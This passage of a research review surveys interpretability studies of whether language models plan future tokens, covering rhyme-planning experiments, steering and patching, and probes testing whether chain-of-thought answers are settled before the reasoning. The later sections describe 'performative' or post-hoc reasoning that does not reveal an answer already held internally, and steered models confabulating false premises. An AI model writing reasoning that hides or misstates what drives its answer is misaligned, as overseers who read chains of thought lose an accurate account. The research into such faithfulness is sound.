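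Ustaomeroglu and colleagues avoided probes for future tokens because a trained probe may do some of the work itself. They used a separate network to sort activations into a limited number of groups, each with its own code. One code, $A$, summarised the model's activations over the whole prompt. Another, $B$, summarised the final-layer activation from which the model chose a particular later token. They then measured the mutual information between the two,

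$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)},$$

where $p(a,b)$ is how often codes $a$ and $b$ occur together. The result is zero if knowing one code says nothing about the other, and it grows as one becomes a better guide to the other. The grouping discards detail, so only comparisons within a task are meaningful.

In the grammar task, the information dropped to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens. In the path-finding task, it stayed high along the path. For short paths with two intermediate points, the prompt activations were more informative about the second point than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal, as a person might.

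They also tested whether the activations carried information about correct answers that the model did not give. Each path-finding problem had two correct paths and a decoy, which shared no intermediate points. When an ordinarily trained model answered with one correct path, its activations on the prompt had 7.6 times as much mutual information with the other correct path as with the decoy. On problems with longer paths, which the model solved only 60% of the time, the ratio fell to 1.45. This result is only a correlation, unlike those of Cruz's tests on chess puzzles with two good lines. The list of links determines which paths are correct, so the activations might contain this information even if the model never compared the paths.

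### Preparation or by-product?

A language model learns to predict one token at a time, so it is not obvious why its activations should contain information about later ones. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will help predict later tokens, even though it doesn't help predict the next one. In breadcrumbs, what the model computes to predict the next token is also useful for later ones. For example, in a story about a storm, a representation of bad weather helps predict the next word and many words after it.

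Training can produce pre-caching because later positions in the text draw on activations from earlier ones. An error at a later position therefore also changes what the model learns to compute earlier. If $\ell_j$ is the prediction error at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ stands for the weights as used at position $i$, the total training signal is

$$\sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j .$$

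The terms with $j > i$ train the model to prepare for later tokens. Wu and colleagues removed these terms, a method they call myopic training. A myopic model can still use its earlier activations, but it isn't trained to compute anything at one position solely to help at a later one. If a myopic model predicts text much worse than an ordinary model, pre-caching must matter.

They first checked that transformers can learn to pre-cache. In an artificial task, the model received a random number $x$ at each position. It usually had to repeat the number, but at unpredictable moments it had to give the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers. The easy solution is to compute each sine as the number arrives, before the model knows whether it will need it. Ordinary training produced models that did this, with errors between 0.003 and 0.096. Myopic models had errors between 0.97 and 1.26,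 while always answering zero gives an error of 1.26.

In English text, the difference was much smaller. A model with the smallest GPT-2's design reached a loss (its average prediction error) of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of earlier context, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation. The gap grew with model size in tests on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, so pre-caching may matter more in today's far larger models.

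Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn's *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) found a much larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with a loss of 3.29 for myopic models and 2.53 for ordinary ones. Their method may explain part of the larger gap. Wu and colleagues let later errors keep training the weights that determine what a position takes from earlier activations. Rofin and colleagues blocked more of the training signal from later errors, which makes it harder for a model to learn to use earlier text at all.

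They also point out a third route, which is that a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a computation learned because it helps at one position will also appear where it has no immediate use.

Even if a model pre-caches, a probe for future tokens may rely on other information. In Gemma 2 2B, Rofin and colleagues erased features one at a time and compared the effects on the next prediction and on later ones. They then trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places further ahead and checked which features it relied on. Features that mainly affected later predictions contributed less to the map than features that mainly affected the next one. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

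That conclusion holds best for short forecasts in general text. A map trained for average performance can mostly ignore a feature that matters only in rare situations, even if the model uses that feature to prepare specific later text. The features with the largest effects on later predictions often concerned programming or formal text structure, where an early symbol can constrain a much later one.

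### Predictable without a plan

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) object to treating successful decoding as evidence of planning. They give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many tokens ahead, even though the model only has to add two each time.

One definition of planning has two conditions. The first, forward planning, requires that an internal representation of a later word cause the model to produce that word. The second, backward planning, requires that the same representation also shape the words before it. When a model completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin", it may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and erasing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This would meet the first condition, but it would meet the second only if the representation also helped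 produce "is", which is unlikely because "is" would follow whatever the capital was.

Hanna and Ameisen then repeated the animal experiment of Dong and colleagues, using activations only from the end of the prompt. In Llama-3-8B, probes predicted which of four animals would appear with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 at nearly every layer, where guessing would give about 0.25. The original result therefore doesn't depend on examples cut off just before the animal appears. Probes on several Qwen-3 models scored below 0.5.

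To see whether the model used this information, they paired prompts that led to different animals and replaced all the activations at the last token of one prompt with those from the other. If those activations determined the choice, the model should have switched to the other prompt's animal. It did in fewer than 10% of cases in every model tested, and in most cases the animal did not change. The sentences also gave little sign of backward planning. In one story, the only words leading up to "fox" were "a small, curious", which would suit many animals.

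This is good evidence that the activation at the end of the prompt does not by itself determine the animal. It is weaker evidence that the model had not prepared one, because the patch left the rest of the first prompt in place, including the opening of the story, and the model could use that text again when it reached the animal. Llama-3-8B, the only one of these models that Dong and colleagues had also used, responded to the patch more than the others. Hanna and Ameisen add that several features might represent the choice, in which case an experiment would have to change all of them.

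Part of the disagreement is about the word "planning". Pochinkov and colleagues define it as decodability and leave open how far the model uses what they decode. Dong and colleagues also speak of planning, but say their probes do not settle whether the decoded information influences the reply. An accurate forecast is possible even if the model has not chosen an animal by the end of the prompt, because the story's opening may simply make one animal more likely. Hanna and Ameisen took their stricter standard from experiments on rhyming couplets, in which researchers changed the word a line was going to end with and checked whether the words before it changed as well.

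## Does a language model use the words it appears to plan?

In a rhyming couplet, researchers know roughly where the rhyme will come and how it must sound, but the model can choose the words before it. It can write the second line word by word and choose a rhyme only near the end, which researchers call improvisation. Or it can choose the last word before starting the line and write towards it. Both methods can produce the same couplet, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell which one it used.

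### The carrot and the rabbit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers used a transcoder with 30 million features to trace what led to "rabbit", and found important features on the newline, the token that separates the two lines. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", and these later made "rabbit" more likely as the closing word. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, with features for rhyme and meaning combining at the end of the second line.

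"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" tested this explanation on the model itself by suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features at a single token and injecting a feature for "green" from another poem. Among the tokens tested, the edit changed the last word of the second line only at the newline, before the model had written any of that line.

The planned word also affected the words leading up to it. When Lindsey and colleagues traced what led the model to write "like", they found that the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote of "a powerful habit" instead and made no comparison.

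They then injected the features for "rabbit" and "green" into the model's activations on a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. A line that had ended in "the peaceful night" became "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Some results were strained, such as a chatbot "who tried to be helpful and green". One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the word's meaning as well as the word itself.

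The 70% figure measures how well an injected word can control the line, not how often the model plans without interference. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The transcoder may have lacked features for the other words, or the model may not always plan. They also call their case studies a biased sample, because their tracing method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

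### Tests for a planned word

The "rabbit" features meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning because they cause the model to produce a later word (forward planning) and shape the words that lead up to it (backward planning). After an input of $n$ tokens, the planned word must come at position $n+k$ with $k>1$, so a representation of the next token does not count as planning.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned a similar idea into a largely automatic procedure. Suppose a model is about to write token $y_n$ and will later write $y_m$. Each feature $f$ in layer $l$ has a direction $W_l[f]$, which is the vector it contributes to the activations. The feature shows future-token encoding if the model's final matrix, applied to this direction, ranks $y_m$ among the top tokens. It shows precursor influence if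 subtracting $\alpha W_l[f]$ at an earlier position, for some positive number $\alpha$, does three things:

- changes the next token, $y_n$
- changes at least one token between $y_n$ and $y_m$
- removes $y_m$ from the output.

A feature that meets both criteria counts as planning.

The researchers applied this to Gemma-2-2B. One task was to write a program that forms the largest possible number from a list of digits. A feature for "sort" was active before the model wrote the first line of code. The model normally began with the name of the list, "digits", and then sorted it. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model began with "max_num =", never sorted the list, and wrote a program that failed its tests.

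The same model showed no planning by these criteria when it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit" for the carrot couplet. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word. This is a single couplet, but results on the programming tasks were also mixed. The model planned in some places and improvised in others, sometimes switching from one token to the next.

The criteria can probably mislabel some features as plans. In a program for a mathematical formula, the earliest feature that the criteria labeled as a plan for a later "2" was in the first layer, at the word "find" near the start of the prompt. The network has combined very little information by that layer, so the feature may reflect a loose association rather than a plan for the formula. Nainani and colleagues exclude other doubtful cases, such as edits that produce nonsense and planned words that already appear in the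 prompt.

### "An accountant"

The shortest plan a model can make is for the word after next. Hanna and Ameisen gave models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The expected answer is "accountant", but the model has to write "a" or "an" first. Because "a" is much more common, a model that ignores the coming noun will tend to write "a". It can choose "an" reliably only if it has some information about the noun.

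Among models in the open Qwen3 family, the one with 14 billion parameters (14B) wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The 0.6B and 1.7B models always wrote "a", and the 4B and 8B models fell in between. In a similar task about how many dogs were left, models below 14B could calculate the number but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog", so the failures to write "an" did not come just from being unable to work out the answer.

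In the 14B model, features for accounting were active at the word "is", and these activated other features that favour "an". To test whether models relied on such features, the researchers set them to zero where a model had chosen correctly and multiplied them by five where it had failed. Where "an" was correct, zeroing the features made it less likely and boosting them made it much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. Boosting random features did not help. Neither edit had much effect where "a" was correct, as expected if "a" is the default and the model needs the noun mainly to override it.

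Hanna and Ameisen's results count against two simpler explanations. The first is that the vector for "accountant" directly raises the score of "an". When they boosted the planning features while freezing all the others, most of the effect disappeared, so the features must work largely through later ones. The second is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit. This is less plausible for "there is 1 dog left", where they found similar planning features for the number.

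Maar, Paperno and colleagues (*What's the Plan?*, 2026) reported that steering a model towards a noun affected its choice of article in all 23 open models they studied, from 1B to 32B parameters. They took the difference between the average activations for questions with answers such as "an eye" and "a heart", and added it to the activations near the end of a new question. Steering towards "heart" made both "heart" and the article "a" more common. Their prompts included an example answer with each article, which may have helped the smaller models.

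However, the steering vector might have favoured "a" directly rather than through "heart". Maar and colleagues examined this problem in a small experiment on Gemma3 27B, using questions such as how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost. When they steered the model towards the answer 1 on this question, it wrote "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When they added "is" to the prompt instead of steering, it never wrote "1", so for this question the vector did more than change the verb.

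The keys question was unusually favourable. On questions whose correct answer was 3, steering produced "is" in 9.4% of cases and "1" in 9.0%. On questions whose correct answer was 1, steering changed the verb in 52.8% of cases but never changed the number. Steering can evidently change the verb without replacing the planned answer, so a changed article or verb is weak evidence of backward planning unless the later word changes too.

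### Rhymes in open models

Maar and colleagues used the same method to study rhyme in the 23 models. For each of ten rhyme sounds, they collected 85 first lines to build steering vectors and 20 to test them. To turn a rhyme on "-ick" into one on "-ain", for example, they added

$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{ain}} - \bar{x}_{\text{ick}})$$

to the activation at one token in one layer, where each $\bar{x}$ is the average activation at that token over lines with that ending. At the last word of the first line, this worked in every model. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. At the newline, it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

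Maar and colleagues also tested for backward planning. They deleted the last word of each couplet's second line and asked the model to supply a new one without showing it the first line. If the model had chosen the earlier words in the second line to lead to the rhyme, the new word should often have the same sound as the deleted one. It did so more often than chance in every model. Lines written under steering led to the rhyme they were steered toward about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs. They conclude that implicit planning is universal in models with 1B parameters or more.

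This test may partly detect the topic of the couplet. First lines that end in "night" are often about darkness, and "light" is a likely word in a second line about darkness even if the model never planned a rhyme. The steering vectors could also encode these topics, since they come from averages over lines that share an ending. The comparison with chance does not remove this problem, because it uses the frequency of other rhyme sounds rather than lines on the same topic.

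Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion about Qwen3, a family that Maar and colleagues had also tested. They had the models complete 985 first lines. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme. At the end of the first line, the researchers suppressed features for that line's rhyme sound and boosted features for a different one. The larger models then produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which meets the condition for forward planning.

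To test for backward planning, researchers removed the last word from second lines that the model had written with and without steering towards a new rhyme. They then steered the model towards that rhyme as it completed each line. If the words in the steered lines prepared for the new rhyme, those lines should have been easier to complete with it. The model did about equally well with both sets of lines, so the steered lines showed no sign of preparing for the new rhyme.

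The two tests could give different answers about the same model. Maar and colleagues hid the first line, so only the second line could suggest a rhyme. This test could mistake a shared topic for planning. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering, so the model had a strong source for the rhyme besides any small help from the second line. Their test could therefore miss weak backward planning.

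Hanna and Ameisen also traced how the larger Qwen3 models find their rhymes. Near the end of the second line, features that mark the approaching line end cause the model to attend back to the end of the first line and copy information about its sound. That information then makes a rhyming word more likely. This is close to improvisation, since the model retrieves the sound only when the second line is about to end.

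In a few couplets, more specific features became active, such as one for "night" before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen used such features to steer models as they continued children's stories. The larger models sometimes built a whole phrase around the feature's word, but few outputs contained the word, made sense and also led up to it. If these features are plans, the plans cover a short phrase rather than a whole line.

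### Decodable at the newline, but rarely used there

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared what probes could decode at the newline with what the model used there. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, training linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the second line's closing word, which came about eight tokens after the newline on average. Probes at the newline predicted this word far better than word frequencies could, although in ordinary text their probes did no better than word frequencies at predicting a token that far ahead.

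The information was also concentrated at the newline. In the largest model of each family, a probe there clearly outperformed one at the first token of the second line. In Gemma-3, the accuracy gap grew from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. Taken alone, these results might suggest that large models store a planned rhyme at the newline and use it later.

Ma and Rui then used activation patching on pairs of prompts such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They copied activations from the second run into the first and counted how often the new line rhymed with "fear". The table shows results averaged over five such pairs, with activations replaced at one token in every layer.

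| Model | Rhymes switched by replacing the last word's activations | Rhymes switched by replacing the newline's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B made much use of the newline. In the other 13 models, replacing the newline's activations switched the rhyme in at most 7% of samples. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B had decodable rhyme information at the newline but apparently did not use it. Ma and Rui suggest that the newline may pick up this information simply because it attends to the preceding word.

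In Gemma-3-27B, information about the rhyme moves from the last word to the newline partway through the network. Replacing the last word's activation changed the rhyme in early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30, where replacing the newline's activation began to work. The newline's effect peaked at layer 33, where the replacement switched the rhyme in 63% of samples (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). The interval is wide because there were only five pairs of prompts. Steering with ten rhyme sounds and many more prompts gave the same pattern.

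The researchers traced this transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. They changed the activation at the last word but let the change reach the newline only through these heads. This switched the rhyme in 57% of samples, which is about 90% of the effect of replacing the newline's whole activation at the best layer. Using five random heads instead had no effect, and neither did patching the MLPs at the newline.

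Patching shows that information inserted at the newline can change the rhyme, but Gemma-3-27B may not depend on the information there in a normal run. Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the last word, to the newline, or to both. The model scored best with neither blocked and still planned well with only one blocked, but it could no longer do the task well with both blocked. It therefore seems to use the newline in addition to the last word, not in place of it.

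### A changed cue or a changed plan?

The last word of the first line is the rhyme cue, the word that the next line must rhyme with. Steering its activation can therefore change the rhyme without changing any plan. Suppose the cue is "fright" and researchers make its activation resemble "fear". A model that uses that activation when choosing a rhyme will then select for words that rhyme with "fear", as it would if the word in the prompt were replaced. Success at this position shows that the model uses the cue, which any rhyming model must do. Steering at the newline is a better test because the newline is not the cue, although a failure there does not rule out a plan stored elsewhere.

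A model may plan a particular word or only a rhyme sound, which many words can share. Lindsey and colleagues found features for particular words. Maar and colleagues tried to steer models between "night" and "light", which rhyme. They could change the chance of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B, less than when they steered between rhyme sounds. At the newline, these two models may store mostly a rhyme sound rather than a particular word.

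Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce the Claude experiment on four open models with 0.6B to 2.6B parameters. In the first tests, where the prompt stopped just before the rhyme word, steering had its effect at the last token of the prompt or, in one case, the token before it, and never at a newline. Random features also had their strongest effects at the end of the prompt, so a single effective position is weak evidence of planning on its own. The Claude result is stronger evidence because the effective position came several words before the rhyme.

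Jacopin then stopped the prompt at the newline, so the model had to write the whole last line of a four-line poem. In one set of tests on Gemma 2 2B, the injected word "around" became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, whereas in Claude the injected word had usually appeared at the end. A typical line from Gemma was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymed with the original poem.

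The choice of features could explain this difference. Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by tracing backwards from a word the model had written. Jacopin had no such tool for these transcoders and chose features by the words they directly promote. Features chosen this way affect the next token, and they might miss a plan that the model stores in another form.

Activation patching avoids this problem because it doesn't require anyone to choose features. Jacopin built pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each. He then replaced one poem's activations at the newline after that word, in every layer, with the other poem's. The other poem's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without patching. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.12), and the test was large enough to detect a rate of about 1.4%.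 The newline activations differed between the poems in a pair, so they contained some information about the preceding word, but the model hardly used it for the rhyme.

This final test covered only Gemma 2 2B, because Llama 3.2 1B rhymed too rarely in this form of poem. The result fits with that of Maar and colleagues, who also found no pronounced newline effect in small models. Jacopin presents the result as a limit on where the Claude finding holds, rather than a refutation. It weakens the idea that small models keep a hidden rhyme plan at the newline, but the original rhyme word remained in the prompt, and the model could have kept a plan at that word.

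Size alone does not explain which models use the newline, since Gemma2 9B does and Llama-3.1-70B does not. Ma and Rui leave open whether architecture or training makes the difference. Steering strength is also difficult to compare across models. When Jacopin repeated part of the work by Maar and colleagues, the steering vectors ranged in length from 4.0 in a 1B Llama model to 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B. The same multiplier can therefore disturb two models by very different amounts, although the size of each model's ordinary activations also matters.

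The best evidence that a model writes towards a particular word several tokens ahead still comes from the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which outsiders cannot fully check because the model and its transcoder are closed. Maar and colleagues point out that planning could also occur on a larger scale. A model might settle on an answer and then write a chain of thought that leads to it, much as Claude wrote a comparison that led to "rabbit".

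## Is a model's answer settled before it writes its chain of thought?

A model can work out its answer while writing its chain of thought, or it can have the answer from the start and write reasoning that leads to it. Cox and colleagues call an answer that the model determines before the chain of thought "pre-committed", and the reasoning that follows it "post-hoc". Readers often can't tell from the text alone which happened, because a model that already has the right answer can still write a correct derivation of it.

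### Yes-or-no answers before the reasoning starts

Cox and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four yes-or-no tasks:

- anachronisms: does a sentence contain something from the wrong period, such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima?
- logical deduction: does a statement fit a few given facts, such as the order of three books on a shelf?
- social chemistry: is an action acceptable?
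- sports understanding: is a sentence such as "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" plausible?

Each prompt included four worked examples with reasoning. The models then wrote their own reasoning and chose between options (A) and (B). Cox and colleagues put "yes" and "no" in random order, so a model's preference for one letter could not help the probe.

The table gives the AUROC of probes at the colon just before the reasoning. The last column shows how many percentage points of accuracy the five models gained on average by reasoning instead of answering directly.

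| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Accuracy gained by reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 1.000 | +1.2 |
| Social chemistry | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 | −0.2 |
| Sports understanding | 0.924 | 0.956 | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.961 | +9.4 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 | 0.878 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.778 | +9.7 |

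The probes predicted the answer almost perfectly on the anachronisms and social chemistry tasks, where reasoning barely helped the models. The probes did worst on logical deduction, and Cox and colleagues conclude that the models work out the answers to that task while writing the chain of thought.

This explanation fits the four tasks only loosely. Reasoning helped almost as much on sports understanding as on logical deduction, yet the sports answers were much easier to forecast. Within logical deduction, the pattern reverses. Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from reasoning and had the most predictable answers, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the least predictable ones. The 2B model was right only 62% of the time on these yes-or-no questions, and the experiment sampled its text at random. Many of its answers may therefore have been close to guesses, and a probe can't forecast a guess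 that the model makes later.

Cox and colleagues suggest that a concept like implausibility, once active for a particular question, determines the model's answer. They do not think the probes found a direction that simply means "my answer is yes", because when they applied the models' final matrix to the probes' directions, the top tokens tended to be general concepts, such as "impossible" for anachronisms. If they are right, a probe for the answer is hard to tell apart from a probe for a property of the question.

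### Removing or corrupting the reasoning

If the question alone determines the answer, removing the reasoning should not change the answer. For each model and task, Cox and colleagues took 50 responses with correct answers, replaced the reasoning with "..." and had the model answer again. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed. The other two were on sports understanding, where Gemma 2 9B changed 52% of its answers and Qwen 2.5 1.5B changed 32%.

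This mainly shows that the models did not need the written reasoning, although Cox and colleagues treat it as direct evidence of pre-committed answers. The question was still in the prompt, so a model could have computed its answer at the point where it had to give one. The logical deduction results suggest that this may happen. Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 3B never changed their answers when their reasoning was removed, even though probes at the colon had scored only about 0.7.

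A second edit kept the reasoning but made it wrong. GPT-5 changed as few words as possible so that the text implied the opposite answer without stating it. On anachronisms, the edit changed 52% to 78% of the answers, even though the probes had predicted answers on that task almost perfectly. On social chemistry, where the probes were equally good, it changed only 10% to 38%. A highly predictable answer can therefore still depend on what the model writes. The probes predict it correctly because the model's own reasoning rarely leads to a different answer.

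### Steering towards the opposite answer

Cox and colleagues next tested whether the probe direction $w$ affects the answer. At the layer where the probe worked best, they changed the activation $x_t$ at every token $t$ after the colon to

$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t + \alpha w,$$

with $\alpha$ as high as 20 for "yes" and as low as −20 for "no". They applied this to questions that the model had answered correctly and steered it towards the wrong answer.

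For every model and task, steering along the probe direction $w$ changed more answers than steering along random perpendicular vectors of equal length. The gap was widest in the larger models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, where random vectors changed fewer answers and the probe directions were no more effective. Most tests had to stop before $\alpha$ reached 20 because the models stopped giving readable answers.

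The steered models often wrote reasoning that was false or did not support their answer. In confabulation, the model states a false premise that supports the new answer. For example, one steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and then accepted a sentence it had previously judged implausible. In non-entailment, the premises are true but the answer does not follow from them. Gemma 2 2B correctly repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then judged the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

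Cox and colleagues use these patterns to reject two other explanations of the steering results. In confabulation, the model produces a falsehood that fits its conclusion, which would be surprising if steering had merely damaged its ability to reason. Non-entailment shows that the answer can change even when the written reasoning still supports the old one, so steering can't work only by changing that reasoning.

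However, the most common result was what Cox and colleagues call hallucination, where a premise is false and the conclusion does not follow either. In a random sample of 200 responses, GPT-5-mini labelled 108 as hallucination, 47 as confabulation and 40 as non-entailment. It labelled the other five as sound, which must be wrong because all the answers were incorrect. Hallucination became more common as steering grew stronger, so general damage to the model probably explains part of the effect at high strengths.

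The steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have made "yes" or "no" more likely at that moment without changing any earlier commitment. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer. They also left the activation at the colon unchanged. Their result therefore shows that a direction found at the colon can influence the answer when added later, but not that the model uses the information stored there. Exchanging only that activation between two questions with opposite answers would test this more directly. When Hanna and Ameisen did something similar with animals in stories, the model's choice rarely changed.

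The results were also weaker in GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, meaning one trained with reinforcement learning to think at length before answering. Its answers were much less predictable than those of the other models, except on anachronisms, where the AUROC still exceeded 0.9. Steering changed only slightly more answers than random vectors did, even on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models depend more on the text they write, but add that their steering method may not suit such models.

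### Easy and hard questions in reasoning models

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS 120B. They compared two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall. GPQA-Diamond contains 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which usually take several steps to answer.

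At successive points in each chain of thought, the researchers tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

- a probe read the activations up to that point
- the model itself had to stop reasoning and choose an option (a forced answer)
- another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the answer it pointed to, or replied "N/A" if it did not yet indicate one.

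Linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance at this. Cox and colleagues had always probed the same position, but these probes had to work anywhere in a long text, where most tokens may contain little information about the answer. Boppana and colleagues therefore used attention probes, which combine activations across tokens using learned weights.

On the recall questions, the probes and forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while the text monitor caught up only later. On the hard questions, all three started low and improved gradually. The researchers fitted a curve to each method's accuracy over the course of the reasoning and compared the slopes. A result near 0 means that the text revealed the answer about as fast as the probes or forced answers did.

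| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is clear in DeepSeek-R1 but much weaker in GPT-OSS, whose value on hard questions is about half its value on easy ones. GPT-OSS also reasoned in fewer steps, which made its curves noisier.

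Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already highly confident internally in an answer but keeps writing without revealing it. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant, it wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe had given the eventual answer a probability above 90% from the start, and that probability hardly changed. "Performative" need not imply an intention to mislead. Boppana and colleagues point out that training mainly rewards correct final answers, so it does little to encourage a model to be brief or to state its answer early.

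In another case, the text and the activations changed together. The question was what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe's confidence in one option rose to 90% during reasoning about Python 2. At step 38, the reasoning turned to Python 3 and identified a difference, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another option. Stopping the model at 90% confidence would have given the wrong answer.

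Reconsiderations, realisations and backtracks were less common when the probe was confident throughout. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence in its answer stayed at or above 90% from start to finish. These responses contained 0.020 such changes of course per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. This supports the view that the changes often reflect real uncertainty, but a twofold difference is much smaller than the abstract implies when it claims that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's forecast. The text changed course after the probe's forecast shifted in some tests and before it in others.

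Stopping the model once the probe is confident shows how much of the text was unnecessary. When researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 at 95% confidence on MMLU and used the probe's answer, they kept 97% of the original accuracy with 68% fewer tokens. On the harder GPQA questions, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of the accuracy, with 50% fewer tokens, so the model often wrote more than it needed even there. But these averages don't show the cases in which the remaining text would have corrected the answer.

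### Forecasting whether the answer will be right

A probe can also predict whether a model will answer correctly, without predicting the answer itself. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) asked Qwen3-8B to solve 1,500 competition-style maths problems, half easy and half hard. After only four tokens of reasoning, a linear probe predicted whether the model would answer correctly with an AUROC of 0.84.

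Much of that score could come from recognising hard problems. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a rule that used only a problem's group would have an AUROC of about 0.77. The probe scored 0.77 among easy problems and 0.72 among hard ones, so it captured some information beyond the group, though this could still reflect difficulty, which also varied within each group. A baseline that used text length and the model's uncertainty about its next token did much worse, reaching at most 0.59 at eight tokens.

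David also capped every response at 512 tokens, and more than a third reached that limit. If unfinished solutions counted as wrong, the probe may partly have predicted which solutions would be too long. The limit also affects the later readings, because easy problems finish early and leave mostly hard ones. David found that this explains most of the apparent decline in the probe's accuracy as the reasoning continued.

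Other researchers found similar signals before the model had written anything. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), Moreno Cencerrado, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues used activations at the end of the question to predict whether the model would answer correctly, though David notes that this worked less well for mathematical reasoning. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) reports that, before the first token of a chain of thought, a probe could predict whether it would succeed, and that the probe outperformed a text classifier that read only the generated words.

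None of this shows that the model already has an answer. A student may know they are likely to fail an exam question before deciding what to write. A correctness probe can similarly predict failure by detecting an unfamiliar topic or a long calculation. Its predictions are therefore weak evidence that the model has already chosen an answer, though they are useful for deciding when to give a question to a stronger model.

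*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) uses a correctness probe to check the reasoning of models that forecast the probability of events. It removes real evidence from a prompt or inserts misleading evidence, then measures how much the model's stated probability changes ($|\Delta\text{prob}|$) and how much the probe's estimate changes ($|\Delta\text{probe}|$). If the stated forecast changes a lot, faithful reasoning should visibly change too. If only the probe's estimate changes, the written reasoning may be leaving something out. Changing the prompt is a stronger test than taking a single probe reading, because it shows which evidence the forecast depends on. But a change in the probe's estimate is harder to interpret, since any edit to the prompt also changes activations for reasons unrelated to the forecast.

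### Answers that become readable only late

In some tasks, a probe finds almost no sign of the answer until the reasoning is nearly complete. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model on 12 tasks. They had trained the smaller model on these tasks with reinforcement learning. Their probe was a small nonlinear network that converted an activation into a form the model's own final matrix could turn into an answer.

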